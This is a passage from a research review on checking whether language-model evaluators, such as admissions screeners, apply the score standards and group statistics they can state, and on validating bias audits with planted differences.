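When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task. In classification, the model decided whether an example fit the concept. In generation, it wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as a particular theme or word. In editing, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

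The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing, which gets half the examples wrong, would score 1. The models misclassified 27.5% of the examples. The table shows the classification error rates without the doubling, and averages the published results over the seven models.

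| Subject | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some of these failures may have little to do with the concepts. The game theory prompts set numerical conditions, such as exact payoffs for particular moves, so a model could understand the concept but get the arithmetic wrong. One condition, for symmetric games, required all the numbers in the payoff table to be different, which is impossible if taken literally, because a symmetric game gives both players the same payoffs when they swap roles. For psychological biases, the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a model that agreed with a dissenting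 psychologist would have been marked wrong. Game theory supplied about 80% of the editing questions, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects how models did on game theory.

### Objections to the experiment

A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the premise about people. Students memorize definitions for exams without being able to apply them, so a correct definition is not a keystone for humans either. The post also complains that the paper has no human baseline and that doubling the error rates makes the results harder to read. (Its own corrected table goes too far, because it halves the generation and editing rates too, and the paper had not doubled those.)

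Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They printed examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. They also simulated a stricter test, which the model had to pass by giving a correct definition and several correct classifications. Performance on ten further examples improved only modestly. If the model had to get all ten right, though, the standard was severe, since a model with 95% accuracy would do so for only about 60% of concepts.

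The missing baseline seriously weakens the argument that models misunderstand things in ways people do not. It matters less for a knowledge check, because anyone using a model as an evaluator needs to know how often it will misapply a standard it can state, whether or not students do the same. The stricter test is the closest parallel to the GPA questions, because it uses correct judgments about some cases to predict judgments about others.

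### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2026. The closest study is *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested two small OpenAI models on a classic economic problem about where competing sellers should locate. It made 135 judgments per model, each recording whether the model described a correct strategy and whether it carried one out. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but acted on it only once.

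GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five test conditions it described and carried out correct strategies at the same rate, 25.9%. The study reports that this closed the gap, but its table still lists a gap of 14.8%. Both can be right if the table counts cases in which the model described a correct strategy but didn't follow it, which also fits all the other figures. On that reading, the model described a correct strategy in seven of the condition's 27 judgments and acted correctly in seven, but did both in only three. Across all five conditions, it would have failed to follow 28 of its 36 correct descriptions. Comparing overall success rates can therefore hide most of the mismatch. An admissions researcher who wants to know whether a model uses what it knows should compare its answer about a college with its decisions for that same college.

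Models can also apply knowledge that they cannot state. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' grammar both by measuring the probabilities they assign to text and by asking them in a prompt. Models generally did better on the first test, so they knew more grammar than their answers to prompts showed. Among Gemma 3 models without chat training, the accuracy gap between the two tests for the best-represented languages fell from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. A small evaluator might likewise fail a knowledge check but still respond sensibly to grades and scores, which would be visible only in its decisions.

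*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, recommends testing how well a model integrates its understanding across different capacities. It also notes that researchers can inspect a model's internal mechanisms, which examiners of people could never do. For admissions, researchers might test integration by asking a model for a college's typical scores, then asking it to place one score among them, and finally asking it to decide on an applicant with that score.

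### Following a written codebook

Political scientists who study protest and violence sort thousands of news reports into categories. They write a codebook that defines each category and settles doubtful cases. Increasingly, they give it to a language model instead of a human coder. The definitions matter because projects use the same word differently. One US project counts rallies in support of a person or cause as protests, while a widely used international scheme excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" will be wrong for at least one of them. "Good GPA" poses the same difficulty because colleges can set different standards for it.

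*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes seven tests of whether a model is using the codebook. The first four need no hand-labeled reports, so a researcher can run them before labeling any. The table gives the results for a 12-category codebook on political violence in Pakistan.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | checks that the model answers only with categories in the codebook | three of four models did well |
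| Definition recovery | copies a definition from the codebook and asks which category it belongs to | three of four did well |
| Example recovery | does the same with the codebook's own examples | three of four did well |
| Order | reverses or shuffles the categories and looks for changed answers | all four models changed answers |
| Exclusion rule | adds a rule that a category does not apply to reports mentioning an elephant | both models tested did poorly |
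| Generic labels | replaces the category names with neutral placeholders | both did worse than with the real names |
| Swapped labels | gives each definition the name of another category | both did worse than with the real names |

Of the four models, Mistral 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B did well on the recovery tests, but OLMo 7B did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it. They also left out Mistral NeMo because its advantage did not justify its extra cost, and continued with the other two. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the four evaluators in the admissions study, which also used a slightly later version of Mistral 7B.

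The models passed the recovery tests but were still not accurate. On the reports from Pakistan, Llama had an F1 score of 0.57 and Mistral 0.53. F1 is a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Recovering a definition only requires finding matching text in the prompt. Like naming the range of the SAT, it shows that the information is available, and a model that fails is probably unsuitable, but it doesn't require the model to judge a new case.

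Success with one codebook also did not carry over to another. All of Mistral's sampled answers about Pakistan followed the rules for labels, but with a 142-category codebook for party manifestos, 45% of the sampled answers broke them. Some gave several labels, and others gave labels that did not exist.

The errors suggest that Mistral often relied on familiar words. It put a statement supporting education funding in a category for supporting welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from it. It also labeled a demonstration as a rally when the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence. In one comparison, removing the definitions and leaving only the category names improved its score.

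The exclusion test addresses this. Halterman and Keith made four versions of the task by adding the elephant rule to the codebook, a sentence about elephants to the report, both, or neither. To pass, a model had to answer all four correctly. One that ignores the codebook can get some versions right by luck or habit, but not all four. An admissions researcher could add an equally arbitrary rule, such as rejecting applicants from one fictitious school, and use the same four combinations. The valid-label test would be much less informative there, because Llama rejected nearly every applicant in the admissions study and "reject" is a valid label.

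### Reordering and renaming the categories

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) applied similar tests to a harder problem. The models read a news report and chose one of 15 categories for what one named party did to another. Small differences in wording change the correct answer. For example, an activist announcing a hunger strike is labeled "threaten", holding it is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield". The four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the same families as those in the admissions study: Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1.

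He and colleagues found that models classified examples better with more detailed instructions. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Over 1,033 examples, the models averaged 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases as well. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, they scored 0.893 with the names alone and 0.914 with the full codebook. Detailed guidance helped most when the everyday meaning of a word did not settle the case. Everyday meaning also does not settle the case of an applicant near a college's cutoff.

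He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the full codebook, which should not affect any answer. On a subset of 312 examples, 21.2% of the predictions changed, but accuracy only moved from 0.619 to 0.625 because corrections and new errors nearly canceled out. Slightly more predictions went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and the latter can have been at most about 10% of the total. Any other changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

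This instability may do little harm to a count of protests, but it could change which applicants get in, even if the overall admit rate stays the same. Reporting only rates and odds ratios would miss such changes, so an admissions audit should also report how many individual decisions flip when irrelevant features of the prompt change.

The tests with altered names gave lower scores. With neutral placeholders, the models averaged 0.519 using the full codebook. When each definition had another category's name, the score fell to 0.081. These are weighted F1 scores, which give common categories more weight, so they are not directly comparable with the macro-F1 figures. In one case, the codebook used the name "aid" for the definition of a threat. Given text saying that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, a model answered "threaten" instead of "aid".

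He and colleagues renamed the entries without updating every mention of the old names in the prompts. The general instructions still told the models to label certain cases as "protest", for example, and a model that followed them would have been marked wrong. The low scores therefore do not show whether the models ignored the definitions and relied on names, or followed conflicting instructions. The reordering test does not have this problem and is better evidence of unreliable use.

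Larger models may follow an unfamiliar standard more closely. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked three leading models to work out the rules of a world in which force equals mass times velocity, rather than mass times acceleration, and to predict what would happen there. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five of its trials but failed three of them overall because its set of rules was repetitive or poorly connected. None of the three models made a numerical prediction that had the right direction but kept a ratio from ordinary physics. The evidence is limited because each model had only five trials. A wholly different physics may also be easier to follow than a category whose definition differs slightly from its usual meaning.

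Admissions researchers could adapt the renaming tests to the SAT. One prompt would call it "Test A" and state its range and average. If the model treated a 1200 on Test A differently from a 1200 on the SAT, the name must be affecting its judgment beyond the stated figures, perhaps through what the model has learned about applicants to that college. Another prompt would date the scores to 2011 and state that year's range and average. If the model still called a 1400 excellent, it would be relying on the familiar scale despite being given the correct one.

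### Doing a task and judging it

Some researchers trust a model to judge a task because it is good at that task. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critical review of language models as judges, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) cite a version of this argument from translation research: a model that can translate can perhaps also tell a good translation from a poor one. Others argue that comparing answers is easier than producing them, so a model can judge work that it could not do itself. Chehbouni and colleagues reply that weakness at a task may still undermine a model's judgments of it.

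The experiments support a connection between stating a standard and applying it, but neither is consistently harder. The study of reference answers found that judges were much worse at grading questions they had answered incorrectly. But Mancoridis and colleagues found that models failed 71% of the time when generating game theory examples and 21% of the time when classifying them, while for psychological biases they failed 16% of the time when generating examples and 35% when classifying them. Inventing a clear case of a bias is probably easier than recognizing one in a stranger's rambling post. Real applications tend to resemble the post, so a model that can describe an ideal applicant may still struggle to judge an ordinary one.

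Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write true and deliberately false examples of their 32 concepts, then classify the same examples in a separate prompt. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%, where guessing would give 50%. o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, did so in under 2%. A contradiction means that the model was wrong at least once, but a consistent model might have made the same mistake both times. In admissions, a researcher could ask a model to write a profile just strong enough for a particular college, then ask the same model for a decision on it. This test needs no outside data, and a rejection would suggest that the standard the model applies differs from the one it described.

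A skilled judge may also apply criteria other than the ones in the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which models often used their own interpretations of the criteria and mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Several studies compared models with the same human ratings of fluency but gave the models definitions that differed from the one the human raters had used, or no definition. Some of the disagreement between a model and a human judge may therefore come from the instructions.

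For admissions, it is not obvious which skill would count as doing the task. A model that could answer every SAT question correctly might still fail to identify 1247 as a low score at Amherst.

### Stated views and decisions

A researcher might also ask a model directly whether it treats groups differently. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared models' answers to direct questions with the choices the models made while playing fictitious people. They tested 12 combinations, varying the person's gender, race or political views in each of four situations, which included deciding whether to evacuate before a possible flood and whether to join a protest against official advice.

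The researchers asked the direct questions by describing a decision and asking which group the person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as an option. In the simulated decisions, the model first wrote 100 characters for each group and then chose an action for each character. GPT-4o showed a significant difference between groups in 1 of the 12 combinations under direct questioning and in 11 of the 12 in the simulations. The largest gap between groups in the simulations averaged 55 percentage points. In the protest scenario, 99 of the 100 Asian characters followed the official advice, while none of the Black or Native American characters did.

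The older GPT-3 had the opposite pattern, with differences in all 12 combinations under direct questioning but only 2 in the simulations, where most of its characters made the same choice whatever their group. Later models gave more neutral answers to the direct questions while their simulated choices became more stereotyped, so a researcher who used only the direct questions would have concluded that the problem was disappearing.

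However, the direct questions let the model answer "unknown", which Li and colleagues did not count as bias, while the simulations forced a choice between two actions. The instructions for writing a character also asked how likely that person would be to take the action, which encourages the model to supply a stereotype. Without that request, GPT-4o showed no significant differences by gender or race in the flood scenario. The study shows that direct questions can miss large differences in what a model does, but it does not estimate how much an admissions model would favor or penalize a group, because the characters were choosing their own actions rather than evaluating applicants.

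Questions about benchmarks are probably less vulnerable to this problem. Developers train models to avoid stereotyped statements about groups, which could make "unknown" the usual reply to a question about race. They have no similar reason to train a model to withhold the SAT's score range. A model could therefore answer questions about scores and grades accurately, deny that a fee waiver would affect its decision, and still admit applicants with waivers more often.

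## Questions about group statistics

A knowledge check can also include questions about how groups differ on a scale. For example, the correct answer to "Do students who use fee waivers average lower SAT scores than other students?" is yes (1053 against 1189 in the College Board's figures for weekend test takers). But unlike the range of the SAT, this fact could give an evaluator a reason to treat two applicants with the same score differently, so knowing it could lead to a disparity. Nghiem and colleagues asked no questions of this kind, so their check does not show what the four models had learned about poorer students' scores.

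### Prejudice, correct beliefs and mistaken beliefs

Economists classify discrimination by its source. In *taste-based* discrimination, an employer dislikes dealing with a group and turns its members away even when they are as productive as anyone else. In *statistical* discrimination, the employer has no such dislike but can't observe how productive an applicant will be, and so uses the group's average instead. Traditional models assume that the employer knows the correct averages. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) adds the case of an employer who acts on wrong averages. People can get averages wrong because they lack information or because they exaggerate a real difference. For example, Florida has a higher share of older people than the rest of the country, and a person may wrongly conclude that most Floridians are old.

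Decisions alone can't separate these sources, just as they can't separate a bonus for one group from a lower cutoff. In the model that Bohren and colleagues use, an evaluator sees a score s, which is an imperfect sign of ability, and assumes that ability in the applicant's group averages μ. The evaluator then combines the two:

estimated ability = (τμ + ηs) / (τ + η)

The weight τ is larger if the evaluator assumes that the group's members are very similar, and η is larger if the evaluator considers the score precise. The answer is yes if the estimate reaches a standard u, so the lowest successful score is ((τ + η)u − τμ) / η. With equal weights, this simplifies to 2u − μ. The table uses equal weights, the College Board averages and invented standards. Every evaluator in the table assumes an average of 1189 for applicants without waivers and holds them to a standard of 1150, so these applicants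 need at least 2 × 1150 − 1189 = 1111.

| Evaluator | Assumed average with a waiver | Standard with a waiver | Lowest successful score with a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group averages, no prejudice | 1053 | 1150 | 1247 |
| Prejudiced, assumes equal averages | 1189 | 1218 | 1247 |
| Some of each | 1121 | 1184 | 1247 |

All three evaluators accept and reject the same people. Comparing their decisions with the true averages would help only if the evaluators had those averages right. If the two groups had the same true average, a researcher who assumed the evaluators' beliefs were correct would call the first evaluator prejudiced, even though it holds everyone to the same standard. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether the discrimination was taste-based or statistical,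 but only seven tested for inaccurate beliefs.

In their own experiment, some participants, the "workers", answered a series of questions. Others, the "employers", saw 20 worker profiles with details such as nationality, gender and age, and stated the highest wage they would pay each person. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better, if anything. Under the usual assumption, this would be prejudice against Americans. But when asked to predict each group's performance, the employers predicted much worse results for the Americans, and this mistake explained most of the gap. After the employers saw the true averages, they changed their offers to further workers in the direction that corrected the error. They probably would not have done so if their false belief had been a cover for dislike.

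Asking an evaluator model about group statistics serves the same purpose as asking it for predictions. Bohren and colleagues also suggest giving evaluators more information of the same kind. For example, an admissions auditor could show a model several SAT results for each applicant. With more results, the group's average should matter less, so a gap that persists suggests a preference. Adding a GPA would not work as well, because the model may interpret grades differently for each group.

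### Which average matters

A correct group average can still be the wrong figure to use. At the Ivy-Plus colleges that Friedman and colleagues studied, students with equal scores earned similar first-year grades. A model that predicted lower grades there for applicants with fee waivers because their group averages 1053 on the SAT would be mistaken. Bohren and colleagues describe a similar error in hiring, where an employer knows the averages of two populations but doesn't realize that one group's applicants are stronger than the group as a whole. It would be more useful to ask a model, "Among students who scored 1200 on the SAT, do those who used fee waivers earn lower grades in college?"

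We also can't tell from a correct answer which group will benefit. The formula above lowers the estimate for an applicant whose group has a low average, while an admissions officer who reads scores in context may treat the same 1200 as a greater achievement. In the admissions study, the odds ratios for fee waivers and first-generation status favored the poorer applicants, so if the models used group averages at all, they did not use them the way the formula does.

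Economists sometimes call accurate statistical discrimination "efficient" because it makes the best use of limited information. Onuchic warns against treating this as a justification for discrimination. In some of the models she surveys, it leads to an inefficient trap in which employers never learn enough about a group's skills.

### Facts about groups and choices between people

In *FACT-OR-FAIR* (later retitled *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*), Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both group facts and decisions about individuals. They collected 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, education, crime and health. For the factual questions, they defined a statistic and asked which group had the highest or lowest value. The options were either men and women, or Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

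The other questions described everyday situations in which a model had to choose one of four fictional people. In one, a teacher judges who is most likely to earn the scores needed for university. The profiles gave only a name, age, gender and race, so Huang and colleagues wanted the choices to spread evenly across groups. They ran each scenario 100 times with random profiles. Some versions added information that might encourage stereotyping, such as which groups ranked highest and lowest on the statistic, or a news story about a member of one group.

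The fairness score is E + K − EK, where E is evenness and K is similarity. Evenness is high when a model's choices spread equally over the groups. Similarity is high when the model chooses the same mix of groups whether the question is about the highest or the lowest value. All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Model | Gender facts correct | Race facts correct | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race | Race choices matching a statistic in the prompt |
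|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.4 | 39.8 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4 | 44.4 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.7 | 47.2 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 45.7 |
| WizardLM-2 | 96.7 | 44.4 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.1 | 52.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 48.6 |

Guessing would get 50% of the gender facts and 25% of the race facts right. The models knew the gender facts well and the race facts poorly. Their ranking on race is uncertain because the score covers only 36 different questions. Huang and colleagues asked each question three times, but with settings that make a model nearly always repeat its answer. With 36 questions, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's score of 54.6% runs from about 39% to 70%.

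The models made little use of the gender facts when they chose between people. In the ordinary scenarios, their choices matched the real statistic 52–54% of the time, barely above chance. When the prompt stated which groups had the highest and lowest values, the match rate rose to 64–67%. For race, it rose from 26–33% to 43–49%. Group statistics therefore influenced the choices much more when they were in the prompt than when the models could only recall them, perhaps because including a statistic implied that the model should use it.

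The fairness score partly hides this effect, because one high measure can make up for a low one. When the prompt included the statistics, GPT-4o's similarity score for race was only 40, but an evenness score of 82 brought its fairness score to 89. A model that chose a man every time would score a perfect 100, since its choices would not depend on the question. Huang and colleagues defend this by arguing that such a model does not link either group with the statistic, but a college could hardly use it as an evaluator.

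### How accuracy limits evenness

Huang and colleagues also prove that accurate answers can't be very even. They measure evenness by entropy, scaled so that 0 means that every answer names the same group and 1 means that all groups come up equally often. Suppose a share a of the answers to a question with k options is correct. The most even arrangement divides the wrong answers equally among the other k − 1 options, which gives

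maximum evenness = [−a ln a − (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / ln k

With four options and 90% accuracy, this is (0.095 + 0.340)/1.386, or about 0.31. It is 0 at 100% accuracy and can reach 1 only at 25%, the level of guessing.

Huang and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off between factuality and fairness, but the bound applies to a single set of answers. If a model is asked 100 times which group has the highest poverty rate, it should name the same group each time. It can still spread its choices evenly when asked which of four strangers is poor. Llama 3.2 got 96.7% of the gender facts right and scored 98 for evenness in the ordinary scenarios. The bound is therefore no reason to prefer an evaluator that knows less about groups.

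Picking equally from every group is also a poor goal for admissions. It suits these scenarios because the profiles contain nothing relevant to the choice. Real applicants have grades and test scores, and when these differ between groups, an evaluator could pick equally only by ignoring them.

### Disease rates

In medicine, group statistics can properly inform a decision. About 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, so a patient's sex is some evidence about the cause of joint pain. But *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 made the patient female in 97% of the example cases it wrote for this disease.

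An exaggeration of this size could cause harm in a diagnosis. Suppose a man's symptoms should give him a 20% chance of having the disease, which is odds of 0.25. If a model used 3% instead of 34% as men's share of patients, with the overall rate unchanged, it would divide his odds by about 11. His estimated chance would fall to about 2%, and a doctor who relied on that estimate might not order a test.

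However, a model that overrepresents a group in its examples might still give the right percentage if asked for it. If two-thirds of patients are women, a model asked for one typical patient could reasonably describe a woman every time. The 97% figure still matters for anyone who uses such cases to train doctors.

Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether gender information inside a model affects its judgment of individual patients. They removed the words that revealed gender from hospital notes about women with anxiety. While the model OLMo 7B processed each note, they inserted the internal activity that the word "Male" or "Female" normally produces. This could change the model's answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the change is not necessarily an error. To judge whether it is, a researcher would need the actual rates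 of depression among men and women with similar notes.

Some of the associations may come from models' training text. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched a large collection of web pages, books and articles for words about race and gender near the names of 18 diseases. Of the race terms they found, 45.7% were terms for Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. Some of these were probably uses of "black" as a color. GPT-4's example cases exaggerated the share of Black patients even more than the text did, especially for conditions such as hypertension and lupus. But the text can't fully explain the associations, because for tuberculosis, GPT-4 wrote too many cases about Hispanic patients even though the text mentioned them too rarely.

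*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) used sentences instead of example cases. It measured the probability that models assigned to statements such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", ranked the groups for each disease by that probability, and compared the rankings with official US rates for 15 diseases. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they have no relationship and −1 when one reverses the other. The publicly available models tested had a median of −0.05, and none exceeded 0.35.

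The race results are hard to interpret because the sentences and the official figures are about different quantities. "Patients are usually white" is about a group's share of all patients, which depends on the group's size, while the official figures give the rate within each group. Indigenous Americans often had the highest rate, but they are too small a group to make up most of the patients. A model that judged the sentences correctly could therefore rank the groups differently from the official rates. The gender comparison avoids this problem because there are about as many men as women, but the models did no better on it.

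The Llama and Mistral models also tended to favor women in Chinese prompts and men in French ones, so a model that passes in one language may not pass in another. Chen and colleagues did not ask the models for the rates themselves. Plečko and colleagues got better answers when they asked about probabilities directly rather than indirectly, so a check that asks for the rates might find more knowledge than these comparisons did.

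### Exaggerated, invented and reversed differences

Example cases from other models contain several kinds of error. GPT-4 exaggerated a real sex difference in rheumatoid arthritis and invented one in heart failure. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients were men, compared with about half in reality. GPT-4o's errors were smaller on average, though it made too many patients female for about a quarter of the 15 heart and circulatory conditions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one model reversed the majority for hypertension, making 79.2% of patients male when the national figure was 42.4%.

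Models trained to reason before answering have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions. At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20% in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

A model can also be wrong about every group at once. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, answer a depression questionnaire as fictitious people. Every group that the study could compare with US survey data scored too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a scale from 0 to 24. Asking which group is more depressed would not reveal an error like this, which is closer to a mistake about the scale itself.

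Asking a model which group scores higher would also not reveal whether it exaggerates the difference. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), a study of political stereotypes, measures exaggeration with γ. If γ is above 0, the average a model gives for a group is (1 + γ) times the group's real average minus γ times the other group's. Suppose a model puts the average SAT score at 1257 for students without fee waivers and 985 for students with them, when the real averages are 1189 and 1053. Since 1257 = 1.5 × 1189 − 0.5 × 1053, γ is 0.5. The model has the right order but doubles the difference, from 136 points to 272. If it made decisions by the formula for estimated ability, with equal weights, the extra points that applicants with waivers needed would also double. A check should therefore require the model to give both averages.

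### When equal treatment is the mistake

An evaluator can err by ignoring a difference between groups. For example, a US clothing store that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law can require it to accommodate a hijab. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognize such cases, using eight sets of 2,000 questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts or law, and four are normative, with answers that depend on values.

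Wang and colleagues report two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of these correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions on which the model distinguished between groups it should have treated alike. A model that always said "no difference" would score 0 on difference awareness. If 1,000 questions called for a distinction and 1,000 didn't, a model that picked the right group on all of the first set but also distinguished between groups on all of the second would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness. A model that guessed would score one-third on both.

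GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored nearly perfectly on two older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Many older tests treat any difference between groups as bias, so a model can do well on them without distinguishing relevant differences from irrelevant ones.

Instructions to be fair usually made difference awareness worse. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answer that neither men nor women were when told to avoid bias. The same could happen in a knowledge check, so if a college's prompt tells the model to be unbiased, a researcher should ask the group questions both with and without that instruction. A wrong answer may come from the instruction rather than from missing knowledge.

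Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had models first decide whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, and then answer the question. On the four normative question sets, this two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and set, including some with recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. But recognizing the difference was not always enough, since supplying the correct answer to the first step did not always improve the final decision.

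The normative questions are also hard to score because a model that gives a different answer may be applying different values. For example, one set marks a model correct if it favors greater efforts to increase the number of Black Americans in occupations where they are underrepresented, a position people disagree about. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose. For admissions, a college would have to settle its own policy on fee waivers and first-generation status before it could mark a model's answer right or wrong.

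### What a pass means

If a model correctly states the SAT's range, it is less likely to produce a gap between groups by misreading the scores. A model that gives the correct average scores for the groups is less likely to rely on false averages, but it could still be prejudiced or use the correct averages against individual applicants. The table shows how these answers combine with the results of a matched-profile audit.

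| Answer about group averages | Gap in the audit | What could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | a preference, use of the correct averages, or both |
| Correct | No | the model doesn't use the averages, or a preference offsets them |
| Wrong | Yes | a preference, use of the wrong averages, or both |
| Wrong | No | the model doesn't use the averages, or a preference offsets them |

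This assumes that the model's answers reflect the averages it would use in a decision, but models do not always act on what they state. If there is a gap, repeating the audit with the correct averages in the prompt can help separate the explanations, although the model may treat the figures as an instruction.

An evaluator can't understand an application without knowing the scale, but it may be able to judge applicants well without knowing any group averages. If the audit finds no gap, a college that wants everyone with the same record to have the same chance has no reason to reject a model for getting those averages wrong. A hospital has more reason to reject one, because wrong disease rates can lead to wrong diagnoses.

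The researcher should also ask about groups in a separate conversation from the one in which the model judges applicants, because earlier answers stay in the model's context. A correct statement about poorer students' averages may change whom the model admits, whereas a correct statement of the SAT's range can only help it interpret the next score. Huang and colleagues found that the statistics in their prompts changed which people the models chose.

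## Testing the audit with known differences

If a bias audit finds no gap, the model may treat the groups alike, or the audit may have been unable to detect a gap. A researcher can test the audit with a *planted difference*, a disparity of known size added to the data to see whether the audit detects it. Asking the model about the SAT can't show whether the audit is able to detect a gap.

The audit also needs to be tested with known differences in merit. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms for bias and competence in screening résumés. Several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience, which Webster calls an "illusion of neutrality". A screener that gives everyone about the same score will also give every group about the same score, even if its judgment is poor.

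### Differences planted in the results

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests for charitable aid one at a time but penalized some groups when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) followed up on this result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, using planted differences in an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care).

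To see whether this happened elsewhere, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They presented 12 profiles in each field, each under 40 names that signal race and gender. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four group contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's). With that many tests at the 5% level, one or two would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction.

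Known differences were added to the triage rankings to check that the audit could detect them. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

| Planted difference | Difference the audit found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted differences, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero, so the audit could not distinguish those two from no difference. The largest real group effect in the rankings was 0.049, about the size of the smallest planted difference. The test therefore shows that the audit would have detected a large bias, but not that it would have detected one of the size in dispute.

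The same limit follows from the standard error. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). For hiring ratings, the standard error was 0.023, so the smallest detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.023 = 0.064 points on the five-point scale. The smallest detectable effect was 0.47 percentage points for yes-or-no hiring decisions and 0.25 positions for hiring rankings.

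Lukk's largest ranking penalty was only 0.067 positions, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more ranked places in hiring. The added data let them rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions for Black names in hiring, but they could not rule one out in lending or triage. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a paper on detecting bias in models' internal activity, recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest before an audit and calculating the sample size needed to detect it. A null result from a smaller sample should count as underpowered, not as evidence of fairness.

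### Effects of the audit itself

Candidates gained 0.11 positions from being listed first (interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, nearly twice the largest group effect, although that difference could be due to chance. *Can AI Judge You?* also found that the order of two résumés affected which one a model preferred. An auditor who always listed one group first could mistake this effect for bias.

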